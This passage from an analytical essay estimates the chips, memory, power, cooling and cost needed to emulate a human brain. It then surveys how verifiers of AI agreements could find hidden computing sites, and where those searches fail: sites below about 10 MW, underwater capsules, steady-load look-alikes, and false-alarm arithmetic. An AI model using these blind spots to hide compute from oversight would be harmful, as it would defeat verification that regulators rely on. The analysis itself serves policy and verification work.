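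Real programs save less than that. When a neuron fires, the program has to reach 2,000 synapses scattered across memory, and GPUs handle scattered memory access badly. Djbinder infers a threefold penalty from tests of one simulator on a single GPU. Nobody has measured the loss across tens of thousands of GPUs, so the memo allows for a saving of 10 to 50 times and describes the lower end as easier to defend. Zanichelli and colleagues say the gains can shrink in large, densely connected networks that fire a lot, because the program has to track so many events at once. They also note that most GPU software for brain models still lacks event-driven methods.

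Event-driven running also reduces memory traffic. If each signal makes the chip read and write 64 bytes, one signal per synapse per second requires about 11 petabytes per second. Since 20,000 H100s can read up to 60 petabytes per second, djbinder concludes that bandwidth no longer limits the design.

That conclusion seems premature, because the same appendix gives scattered reads only 10 to 30% of a chip's peak bandwidth, or 0.3 to 0.9 terabytes per second per H100. The 11 petabytes would then need 12,000 to 36,000 chips, about as many as djbinder's final answer. Three signals per second would triple the number of chips, while storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 would reduce it by about a third. So bandwidth stops being the main limit only if the average synapse receives around one signal per second or fewer. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip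 Memory Accelerators* (2026) similarly describes these simulations as needing little arithmetic but frequent and often irregular memory access.

### Where the figure of 20,000 chips comes from

Idle synapses no longer cost any arithmetic, but the program still has to keep all of them in fast memory. Djbinder's estimate follows from how much space that takes:

1. Each synapse gets 16 bytes, enough for three 32-bit numbers and a 32-bit address. For 170 trillion synapses this is 2.7 PB, which would fill 34,000 H100s at 80 GB each.
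2. Long-term learning needs extra variables, which double the total to about 5.4 PB, or 68,000 chips.
3. Storing most of the numbers in 16 bits cuts this to about 3.5 PB, or 44,000 chips.
4. Dropping the weakest synapses brings it down to 2 PB in the central case and 1 PB in the optimistic one, or 25,000 and 12,500 chips.

The memo rounds these results down to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000. Twenty thousand H100s hold 1.6 PB, so the central figure is about a fifth too low by the memo's own reasoning, and it leaves no memory for the program itself. The memo also gives the result in H100-equivalents, a unit of speed, although it is counting 80 GB portions of memory.

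According to djbinder, Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work on the appendices, while the ideas and main text are djbinder's own, so the numbers need checking. The inputs come from data files that Zanichelli and colleagues published with their report, and the memo names the rows. Their product is indeed 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The neuron figure equals 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, which is within the range the 2025 report gives for Hodgkin–Huxley models. The memo's use of 32-bit numbers also matches the report's assumption.

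The appendix makes one error in estimating that the arithmetic needs about 5,000 H100s. It counts the gain from 16-bit numbers twice, once as fewer operations and again as a faster chip. Counting it once gives about 9,000, while adding up the neurons and synapses separately gives nearer 3,000. With either figure, an emulation needs more chips to store its synapses than to update them, so the error does not change the result.

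Pruning matters much more, because the central estimate depends on it. The case for pruning is that synapse strengths are very uneven and the weakest synapses may contribute little. Djbinder says that nobody has validated this for detailed brain models. It seems especially doubtful for an emulation that learns, since a weak synapse may strengthen later, and a model that has deleted it can't store a memory there. Without pruning, the estimate is 44,000 chips. If the learning variables also need 32 bits, the memo's total rises to 4.5 PB, or 56,000 chips.

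The same arithmetic applies to added biological detail. Each additional 32-bit number stored per synapse takes 0.68 PB, the memory of 8,500 H100s. If capturing how a synapse learns takes twenty more numbers, the emulation needs another 170,000 chips. Detail in the neurons takes much less memory. Five compartments per neuron with four numbers each take 7 TB for the whole brain, and even 500 compartments per neuron would add only 0.7 PB.

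Working software provides a separate check that shares only the synapse count with the memo. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated simple point neurons and put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64 GB chip of an Italian supercomputer. That is at most 25 bytes per synapse, including the tables that route signals between chips. They also tried networks with 50% more synapses per chip, which lowers the maximum to 17 bytes. At 17 to 25 bytes per synapse, a human brain would need 36,000 to 54,000 H100s. This suggests that 20,000 is optimistic and that 40,000 would be a better central figure unless pruning works.

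Golosio and colleagues ran their networks on up to 1,024 GPUs. For larger networks, they had four GPUs build only their own share, without simulating any activity, to see whether it would fit in memory. From this, they project that JUPITER, a European exascale machine, could hold 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, about 60% of a human brain's synapses. The Fudan cluster had only 224 terabytes of GPU memory, less than 5 bytes for each of its 47.8 trillion synapses, so it must have stored far less data per synapse than Golosio's networks do.

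Fast memory is hard to avoid for an emulation in real time. The synapses could be stored more cheaply in ordinary server memory, which also comes in much larger amounts per machine, but a server processor reads that memory at roughly 0.6 terabytes per second, even when the data are in a convenient order. Supplying 11 petabytes per second would take at least 18,000 such processors.

### Schons's 20,000

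Schons also gives 20,000 GPUs for a human brain, using the simplest possible neurons, and 20 GPUs for a mouse. The agreement with the LessWrong memo adds little support for the human figure, because the two estimates share most of their inputs. Schons led the 2025 report that supplied the memo's data, and assumes 1 to 3 PB of memory in a footnote to the essay, close to the memo's 1 to 3.5 PB. Dividing similar amounts of memory by the capacity of similar chips gives a similar number of GPUs. Using simple neurons rather than five-compartment ones makes little difference, because synapses take up most of the memory in both models.

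The two estimates rest on conflicting calculations. Schons assumes about 10 exaFLOP/s, or 500 trillion operations per second on each of the 20,000 GPUs. That is half of an H100's peak and more than seven times what djbinder allows for the chip's general-purpose cores. Schons also expects the GPUs to spend most of their time moving data, so 20,000 may not be enough for real-time emulation, whereas djbinder's figure is meant to be enough.

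### Links between chips

Michael Andregg thinks most estimates of the compute needed for brain emulation neglect communication. *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (Andregg, 2023) divides the requirement into memory, links and processors, and prices networking equipment at about $10 per gigabit per second. We can use that price to make a rough estimate of the networking cost for 20,000 chips.

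Each chip would hold 4.3 million neurons. In the worst case, where each neuron's 2,000 synapses all sit on different chips, one firing per second would require every chip to send 8.6 billion messages per second. At 4 bytes each, that is 275 gigabits per second, within the 400 that a typical H100 connection carries. The equipment for the whole machine would cost about $55 million. The real traffic could be lower, because most of a neuron's connections are to its neighbours. In the Fudan model, only 29% of cortical connections left their own region. But if each neuron fired three times a second, the worst case would exceed what the connection can carry.

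The number of messages matters as well as their size. In each step of 0.1 milliseconds, a chip would have about 43 notices, or 172 bytes, to send to each of the other chips. Sending each chip its own message at every step would take 200 million messages per second from every chip. The usual network card in an H100 server is rated for 330 to 370 million per second, so this traffic alone would use more than half of its capacity. Relay machines like the Fudan team's ease the load by bundling signals. A program can also exchange signals less often, since those between distant regions take a millisecond or more to arrive in a real brain. Both methods work, but they complicate the software, and nobody has tried them at this scale with individually stored synapses.

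For networks of simple neurons, Golosio and colleagues call communication between machines the main bottleneck. Their largest realistic test was a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. On 32 older GPUs, it ran about 15 times slower than real time. A human emulation would have about 7,000 times as many synapses.

Communication also limits how much faster than real time an emulation could run. All the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. On 20,000 chips, updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds of each 100-microsecond step. At five times human speed, a step would last 20 microseconds, which leaves a little time for signals. At ten times, it would last 10 microseconds, less than the neuron updates alone require. Djbinder therefore expects emulations to run at no more than about five times human speed.

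### Power, heat and floor space

An H100 chip draws 700 watts. The processors, memory, network cards and fans around it, together with the building's cooling, bring the total to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 20,000 chips draw 26 MW, and the range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips draws 13 to 52 MW. At 26 MW, an emulation would use over a million times as much power as the 20-watt brain it copies.

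The design needs its chips mainly for their memory, so their cores would often be idle. Arithmetic would occupy between an eighth and a half of 20,000 H100s. Idle chips use less power, so the actual power draw might be closer to 1 kilowatt per chip, or 20 MW in total. It probably would not fall much further, because the memory, network and fans keep running while the cores are idle.

All of this electricity turns into heat, which the site must remove as fast as it is produced. Removing 26 MW with outside air that warms by 15 °C takes about 1,400 cubic metres of air per second, or roughly the volume of an Olympic swimming pool every two seconds. Evaporative cooling would instead use about 11 litres of water per second, or nearly a million litres a day. Closed-loop chillers avoid most of the water use, but a large one removes 1 to 2 MW, so the site would need roughly 15 to 25 of them on the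 roof or in the yard, plus spares.

The computers take up less room than the equipment that serves them. Eight H100s fit in one server, and four such servers in a rack draw about 40 kilowatts, so 20,000 chips fill 625 racks. With aisles, that is about 1,700 square metres. Transformers, chillers, pumps and backup generators could easily double or triple that area, to about the size of a large supermarket. An owner could pack the racks more tightly, but the chips would produce the same amount of heat.

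### The hourly cost

At $2 per chip-hour, which djbinder takes as the current cloud price, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, with a range of $20,000 to $80,000. Running one emulation all year would cost about $350 million. Electricity is a small part of the hourly cost, at around $2,000 for 26 MW at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Someone running a covert site would probably have to buy the chips, because a cloud company would know its customer and could see a workload this large. An H100 commonly sold for about $30,000 when it was new, so 20,000 of them would cost $600 million. Spread over five years, that is $13,700 an hour, or about $16,000 with electricity, not counting the building and staff. Owning is therefore cheaper than renting, but the owner has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars up front for each mind, unless several minds take turns on the same chips.

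The number of chips in the world also limits how many emulations can run. Djbinder uses a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, which would be enough for 2,000 emulations if all the chips were used for them, or 20 if 1% were.

### The same sum on a newer chip

Memory sets the size of the machine, so a chip with more memory reduces the number of chips needed even if it is no faster. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, has 288 GB, 3.6 times as much as an H100. Holding 2 PB would take about 7,000 B300s, in 97 racks of 72. Each chip draws up to 1.4 kW, or roughly 2.2 kW with its share of the rack and cooling, so the whole emulation would draw about 15 MW. Holding the same 2 PB in H100s would take 25,000 chips and 33 MW, more than twice the power. For emulations needing 1 to 3.5 PB, B300s would draw 8 to 27 MW.

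The B300 racks would need about 300 square metres of floor, less than a fifth of the space for the H100s, but the cooling plant would shrink only in proportion to the power. An emulation on B300s would cost less than $40,000 an hour if each chip rented for under $5.70 an hour.

Adding still more memory per chip would help less. The arithmetic requires the equivalent of 3,000 to 9,000 H100s, and the B300's general-purpose cores are only modestly faster than the H100's, so 7,000 B300s may have little spare computing capacity. It would also be hard to run such a machine much faster than real time, because each chip has three times as many neurons to update per step.

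El Capitan, an existing supercomputer, gives a rough comparison. It has 5.4 PB of fast memory and drew about 30 MW when it set its speed record, or 5.5 MW per petabyte. The B300 draws about 7.6 MW per petabyte and the H100 about 16 MW. Two petabytes on El Capitan's hardware would draw about 11 MW, excluding some of the building's cooling.

### Brain-like hardware

Neuromorphic chips compute only when a signal arrives, as the brain does, and keep memory and processing together, so they avoid most of the traffic described above. The largest such system is Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories. Zanichelli and colleagues list it at over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It is about the size of a microwave oven, and Intel rates its maximum power at 2,600 watts.

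A human brain needs about 1,330 Hala Point machines when scaled by synapses, drawing 3.5 MW and filling 190 racks. Scaling by neurons gives only 75 machines drawing about 195 kW, which a small office building could supply. That estimate is too low because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, while a human brain has nearly 2,000.

Even 3.5 MW is too low, because Intel's synapses hold very little data. Hala Point has 140,544 cores with 192 kilobytes of memory each, or 27 GB in all, which is less than two bits for each of its 128 billion synapses. The five-compartment model keeps at least 16 bytes per synapse before compression. Holding the emulation's 2 PB would take about 74,000 Hala Points and 190 MW, several times the power GPUs would need. Hala Point breaks even with the B300 at around one byte per synapse, where a brain would take 6,300 Hala Points and 16 MW. Brain-like hardware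 therefore saves power only if a person would survive having each synapse reduced to a few bits.

The neurons are a second obstacle because their Hodgkin–Huxley compartments change continuously, so they fit poorly on hardware that works only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues make the same point about event-driven software. Fine time steps are also a problem. SpiNNaker, a British neuromorphic machine, uses steps of 1 millisecond. According to *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, it had to run 20 times slower than real time to simulate a standard model of a small patch of cortex in 0.1-millisecond steps. Researchers later reached real time by rearranging how the machine handled its synapses, but only for that model, and a whole brain would need the same kind of work.

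None of this rules out a future neuromorphic chip with dense memory. The physical case for one is strong, since the brain runs on 20 watts. But the 195-kilowatt estimate for an emulation on today's neuromorphic hardware is wrong by a factor of about 1,000 if the emulation has to keep the same state per synapse as the GPU version.

### The footprint at each level of detail

The table converts each level into H100s, assuming each chip has 80 GB of memory, performs 67 trillion operations per second, draws 1.3 kilowatts and costs $2 an hour. The chip count is the larger of the number needed for memory and the number needed for speed. Rows marked "extrapolated" have no published chip count, so their counts come from dividing a storage or speed figure by what one chip provides. These counts ignore the links between chips, so they are more likely to be too low than too high, except where a more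 efficient program could skip some of the work.

The slow chemistry row assumes 100 concentrations at every synapse, stored as 32-bit numbers and updated once a second. This is a guess at what learning might require if a few numbers per synapse are not enough. The figures in the last two rows come from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 table. An emulation at the chemical level would draw about ten times as much power as humanity now uses from all sources, and emulation at lower levels would be even less feasible.

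| Level of detail | State (PB) | What sets the chip count | H100s | Power | Cost per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.05 | memory capacity | 600 | 0.8 MW | $1,250 | extrapolated |
| Spiking neurons | 1–3 | memory capacity | 20,000 | 26 MW | $40,000 | Schons for chips |
| Five compartments, event-driven, 16-bit numbers | 1–3.5 | memory capacity | 20,000 (10,000–40,000) | 26 MW (13–52) | $40,000 ($20,000–80,000) | LessWrong memo |
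| The same, no pruning, 32-bit learning variables | 4.5 | memory capacity | 56,000 | 73 MW | $112,000 | extrapolated from the memo |
| Five compartments, clock-driven | 2.7 | memory bandwidth | 400,000–1,000,000 | 520–1,300 MW | $0.8–2 million | LessWrong memo for chips |
| Slow chemistry at each synapse | 68 | memory capacity | 850,000 | 1,100 MW | $1.7 million | extrapolated |
| Electrophysiology, 10,000 compartments per neuron | 10 | arithmetic | 150 million | 195,000 MW | $300 million | extrapolated |
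| Chemical concentrations, fast updates | 1,000 | arithmetic | 150 billion | 195 million MW | $300 billion | extrapolated |

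## How computing sites are found and at what size the search fails

One emulation on H100s draws about 26 MW, all of which leaves the site as heat. Anyone searching for unregistered emulations would therefore look for cooling equipment, a steady supply of electricity, purchased hardware and maintenance staff, which every computing site needs. All of these leave less evidence at smaller sites. Most of the research on them comes from people who want to enforce limits on AI.

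### Cooling equipment seen from above

AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually sits outside, on the roof or around the building. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, explains how Epoch AI catalogues the largest sites from satellite images and documents. The group's analysts look for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup diesel generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. A warehouse or factory may have one of these but rarely has all three.

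The cooling units also reveal roughly how much power the site uses. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which gives the heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. The power of the computers is then

$$\text{computer power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

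where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of computer power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method depends on recognising the equipment, though. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

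Each of the Omaha towers removes about 30 MW of heat, so one tower could cool an emulation. Each of its fans would be about 18 pixels wide in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, identifying the main features of a data centre requires a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. The small fans on air-cooled chillers are usually distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres.

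Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is much easier than searching a whole country for one. Epoch AI usually starts from a news story, company announcement or permit that names a town or county, then searches that area. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images good for following construction but poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometres a day, while one analyst can review about 100. At that rate, one person would need about 90,000 working days to review the land area of the United States once. The images would cost about $140 million at $15 per square kilometre, the low end of commercial prices.

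On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is not hidden. Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, concentrates on the largest, and says it misses many below 100 MW. Some ordinary sites are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

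### Heat seen by infrared satellites

An infrared satellite measures how warm a surface is. It detects the hot metal of a cooling unit much better than the hot air the unit blows out, and most of a site's heat leaves in that air or in water vapour. How well it detects a small warm object depends on its pixel size. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives pixel sizes of 100 metres for Landsat-8, a US government satellite, and 3.5 metres for HotSat-2, a commercial one.

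Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each large chiller covers 30 square metres and its top is 15 °C warmer than the ground around it. A 26 MW emulation site with 20 chillers would have 600 square metres of warm surface, enough to raise the average temperature of one Landsat-8 pixel by about 0.9 °C. That is no more than the usual difference between a dark roof and a lawn. A 1 MW site with a single chiller would raise it by 0.05 °C. HotSat-2 could detect even the single chiller, which would fill two or three of its pixels, but it would also detect the chillers on supermarkets.

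Infrared images are more useful for checking whether a known site is running than for finding hidden ones. SatVu (2025), the company behind the HotSat satellites, published a 3.5-metre image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas, that shows its cooling systems and substations at work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), however, describes infrared as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because the heat is difficult to mask. The total amount of heat is difficult to mask, but whether a satellite can see it depends on how it leaves the building, and clouds often block the view.

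### Steady demand for electricity

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night. A data centre uses nearly the same amount around the clock, so utilities can identify one from its electricity records even if the building looks ordinary. They already find illegal cryptocurrency mines this way. An emulation running in real time would probably draw even steadier power than a chatbot service, which gets less use at night. The emulation would use about 230 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes.

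Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load does not show what the electricity is for. Other customers that draw a steady 10 MW include metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, which can together draw 10,275 MW. These customers make it impossible to identify a computing site from its load alone, but they hinder a search less than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. Few businesses draw 10 MW day and night, and a smelter is easy to tell from a building full of computers. If utilities listed these customers, inspectors could visit all of them.

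This method works only if the utilities cooperate. A government can order its own utilities to report large customers, but it can't order another country's to do so. Wasil and colleagues therefore include espionage among the ways to get the data.

### Permits, purchases and people

Builders of data centres usually need permits. An American site with backup diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and power of the generators. Comparing permits with photographs can reveal what a company did not declare. In Memphis, the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs taken by early 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones.

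Purchases leave records as well. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for 50 emulations at 20,000 chips each. Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips the records miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, but estimated the true number at 660,000. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks and customs officials could flag unusual purchases, much as banks already report suspected money laundering.

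A site of this size also needs staff who know what it is. Meta trained its AI model Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, close to the number one emulation needs. Teague and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of that training, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 20,000 chips would be interrupted about every two and a half hours. Some failures are in software, but a technician has to be on site to fix loose connectors and dirty optical fibres.

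The chance that someone talks grows quickly with the number of people involved. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of reporting the site in any year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report within *t* years is

$$1-(1-p)^{nt}$$

If each of 30 people has a 1% chance per year of reporting the site, the chance that at least one does is 26% in the first year and 78% over five years. With three people, it is 3% and 14%. Nobody knows *p*, each person's annual chance of reporting, for an emulation farm, and an owner would presumably choose loyal staff. Rewards could raise it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and in one case against Merrill Lynch, three informers shared $83 million. Wasil and colleagues propose similar payments for reports of undeclared data centres.

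### How the signals fade as a site shrinks

Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents to find the size at which each search method stops working. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, so the sites draw about 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW.

| Site | Cooling equipment | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment | Similar electricity users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | few buildings of the same size | 335–1,325 data centres worldwide, smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
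| 1 MW | air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, large hospitals, cold stores |
| 100 kilowatts | packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | millions of US businesses |

The 10 MW site stands out because its cooling plant could serve a skyscraper, while its computers fit in about 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But 3% of nearly 6 million buildings is still well over 100,000, so a cooling tower at a small building is weak evidence unless it is far too large for the building.

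A 1 MW computing site is hard to identify from its cooling equipment. Cooling towers pay off only above 5 to 10 MW, so vendors' designs for smaller sites use air-cooled chillers, long boxes like those on a hospital roof. A 100-kilowatt site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its air conditioners look like those used elsewhere. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the extra detail doesn't distinguish this equipment from ordinary cooling equipment.

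The counts of data centres come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 100 kW. They thought this estimate was probably too low because they lacked data on company-owned and Chinese sites. They did not count sites above 1 MW separately.

The best evidence for the 10 MW threshold is an image classifier, published in 2025 by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its test set and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites in the test or the false alarm rate, and they acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis.

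Four misses are weak evidence about how often the program fails on small sites. A program that recognised half of them would miss four in a row one time in 16. The result for large sites is also hard to interpret without knowing how many there were. If there were only ten, a program that recognised three quarters of such sites would get all ten right about 6% of the time. The test had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. It also started with images of sites that somebody had already located, which is easier than searching a whole country.

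### Counting false alarms

A search that covers many buildings will mostly flag innocent ones unless its false-alarm rate is very low. Suppose *H* hidden sites exist among *N* ordinary ones. The search flags a share *s* of the hidden sites and wrongly flags a share *a* of the ordinary ones. The chance that a flagged site is really a hidden one is

$$\frac{sH}{sH+aN}$$

The table below assumes ten hidden sites, a search that flags 90% of them, and a false-alarm rate of 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, since Clymer's false-alarm rate is unknown. For ordinary buildings, the 1% is the share that the search mistakes for data centres. For legal data centres, which an image classifier is right to label as data centres, it is the share whose owners or records don't match the official list.

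| Where the search looks | Ordinary sites | Visits to innocent sites | Chance that a flagged site is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 MW, worldwide | 335–1,325 | 3–13 | 40–73% |
| Data centres above 0.1 MW, worldwide | 10,000–30,000 | 100–300 | 3–8% |
| All commercial buildings, United States only | 6 million | 60,000 | 0.015% |

Checking legal data centres is manageable at any size, since a small inspectorate could make 300 visits in a year. But these checks find a hidden site only if its owner has passed it off as a legal data centre. A hidden site in an ordinary rented warehouse would be among the 6 million buildings in the last row, where about one flagged building in 6,700 would hold a hidden site.

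If two inspectors spent a day at each building, 60,000 visits would take about 480 people a year. A rich government could pay for that, but the law would be a larger obstacle, because a court would be very unlikely to let officials into a building on a one-in-6,700 chance that it holds a hidden site. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would cut the visits to 6,000 and improve the odds to about one in 670. The assumption that the search flags 90% of hidden sites is optimistic for small ones, since Clymer's program found none of the four it was given.

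Inspectors can ignore every building that uses too little electricity to house the site they are looking for. They can skip most of the 6 million buildings when looking for a 26 MW emulation, but they would have to consider a large share of them to find a 100 kW site.

### Combining signals

Requiring two signals can reduce false alarms. Suppose that inspectors visit a building only if it looks like a data centre from above and has a suspiciously steady load, and that each test wrongly flags 1% of buildings. If the errors are independent, both tests will wrongly flag 600 of the 6 million buildings, compared with 60,000 for one test alone. The search will also miss more hidden sites. If each test catches 90% of them, only 81% will be caught by both.

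The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. A hospital has large chillers and runs all night, so it tends to fail both tests. If a fifth of the buildings that fail the first test also fail the second, the inspectors would have 12,000 to visit. The best second signal is one unrelated to how a building operates, such as a purchase record or a tip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of redundancy. It describes six largely independent layers for checking compliance, each of which could in principle work alone. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect the people-based layers to be ready soonest and to help with every part of the problem, including hidden data centres,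 but are unsure how well they would work against loyal accomplices. They treat satellite images as a supplement, less robust than any of the six layers.

Intelligence agencies may also see more than open researchers do, because they have sharper images, intercepted communications and informers. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that agencies might find sites below their 10 MW threshold. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, argues that several detection methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a secret AI training operation going. But AI training is a larger target than a single emulation, and classified capabilities are hard to rely on without evidence of what they are.

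*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious, arguing that covert data centres may be hard to detect and that regulators should mainly track chips through the supply chain. It still expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Both positions allow for searching and differ mainly on how much a government should rely on it.

### Sites that someone wants to hide

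Most of this evidence comes from companies that had no reason to hide. A determined owner can weaken every signal, though this usually makes the site more expensive, slower or less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider this range very uncertain and think a site at the top of it would be difficult to hide. Their only upper limit is a rough one, based on the number of chips nobody can account for.

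Teague and colleagues examined a hypothetical seabed data centre in detail, assuming 100,000 H100s drawing 150 to 200 MW at a depth of about 35 metres. Supplying power and cooling would be feasible, but a large AI training run needs constant repairs, which are very hard to make in a sealed capsule under water. Only a wealthy state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency would have reason to try.

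They expect infrared satellites to miss such a site in most coastal waters. The heat would mix with moving water on its way up and warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. HotSat-2's sharper pixels would not help, because its sensor uses a single infrared band and measuring sea temperature accurately takes two. Underwater microphones would have a better chance. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the mains frequency, and a floating microphone might hear the site from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so false alarms would be a problem, as they are with satellites.

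Construction is harder to hide. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need. Cable-laying ships normally broadcast their positions. Few shipyards can build large pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding a site on land would be easier and that searchers should combine several methods.

An emulation would draw about a sixth as much power as the underwater site studied, so it would be harder to detect by heat or sound. It would still need a cable, ships and capsules, and repairs would be nearly as awkward. It would be more than ten times as large as anything now running under water. The largest operating site, off Shanghai, drew 2.3 MW in May 2026 and is only partly submerged.

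### One emulation against the 10 MW line

One emulation on H100s would draw 26 MW, which is 2.6 times the size of the smallest site that Clymer's program can be expected to recognise. Even the optimistic estimate of 10,000 chips comes to 13 MW, or more if nobody can prune the synapses. Satellite images and electricity records should be enough to find the site unless its owner tries to hide it, in which case 20,000 chips falls within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out.

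On B300s the footprint is closer to the size at which the search fails, at 15 MW in the central estimate and 8 MW in the lowest. Clymer's program had no test cases between 3.2 and 10 MW, the range that would include an 8 MW site.

Findings about AI data centres carry over well to emulation farms where they depend on power draw, because the same draw needs the same electricity supply and cooling whether the chips are training a chatbot or running a mind. Even if idle cores cut the draw to 20 MW on H100s, it would still be twice the threshold. A search for emulations should set its threshold in megawatts because H100-equivalents, which measure speed, carry over less well.

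Paper trails would help find emulation sites only if the emulations run on AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, as do most proposals for tracking chips. Network traffic would reveal even less about an emulation than about AI training, which already shows little outside the building, because a single mind holding a conversation would send and receive hardly any data.

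A limit on emulations would still be easier to enforce by search than the limits some people want on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Such a cluster draws about 20 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to find, whereas an emulation would need a cluster about 1,250 times as large.

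The estimated number of hidden minds rises sharply if each is assumed to need much less computing power. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a July 2026 LessWrong post about a plan to slow AI development, a reader quotes an estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before an agreement began. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for any later effort to find them. The reader worries that a secret project could use this hardware to run a simulated brain, and assumes that one brain needs one petaFLOP/s. At that rate the chips could run more than a million minds, compared with 75 if each mind needed 20,000 chips.

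The level of detail an emulation requires could affect its detectability more than any improvement in searching. If modeling groups of neurons were enough, the 0.8 MW footprint would look like that of a hospital's cooling plant, although such a model would not preserve one person's wiring. If an emulation had to track slow chemistry at every synapse, it would draw about 1,100 MW, more than three times the 300 MW planned for Colossus in 2025, and searchers could find it without a classifier.

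## What the policing of illegal cryptocurrency mining shows

Nobody has yet tried to hide an emulation farm, but thousands of bitcoin miners have hidden small groups of computers that run day and night, because they steal their electricity or live where the government restricts mining. Their machines make random guesses until one satisfies a rule, and the winner earns new coins. The work takes power and cooling but little internet bandwidth, so a few dozen machines fit in a shop or a house. Most of the sites that police in Malaysia and Iran describe draw between 10 and 400 kilowatts, far below the 10 megawatts under which satellite searches begin to fail.

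### Malaysia

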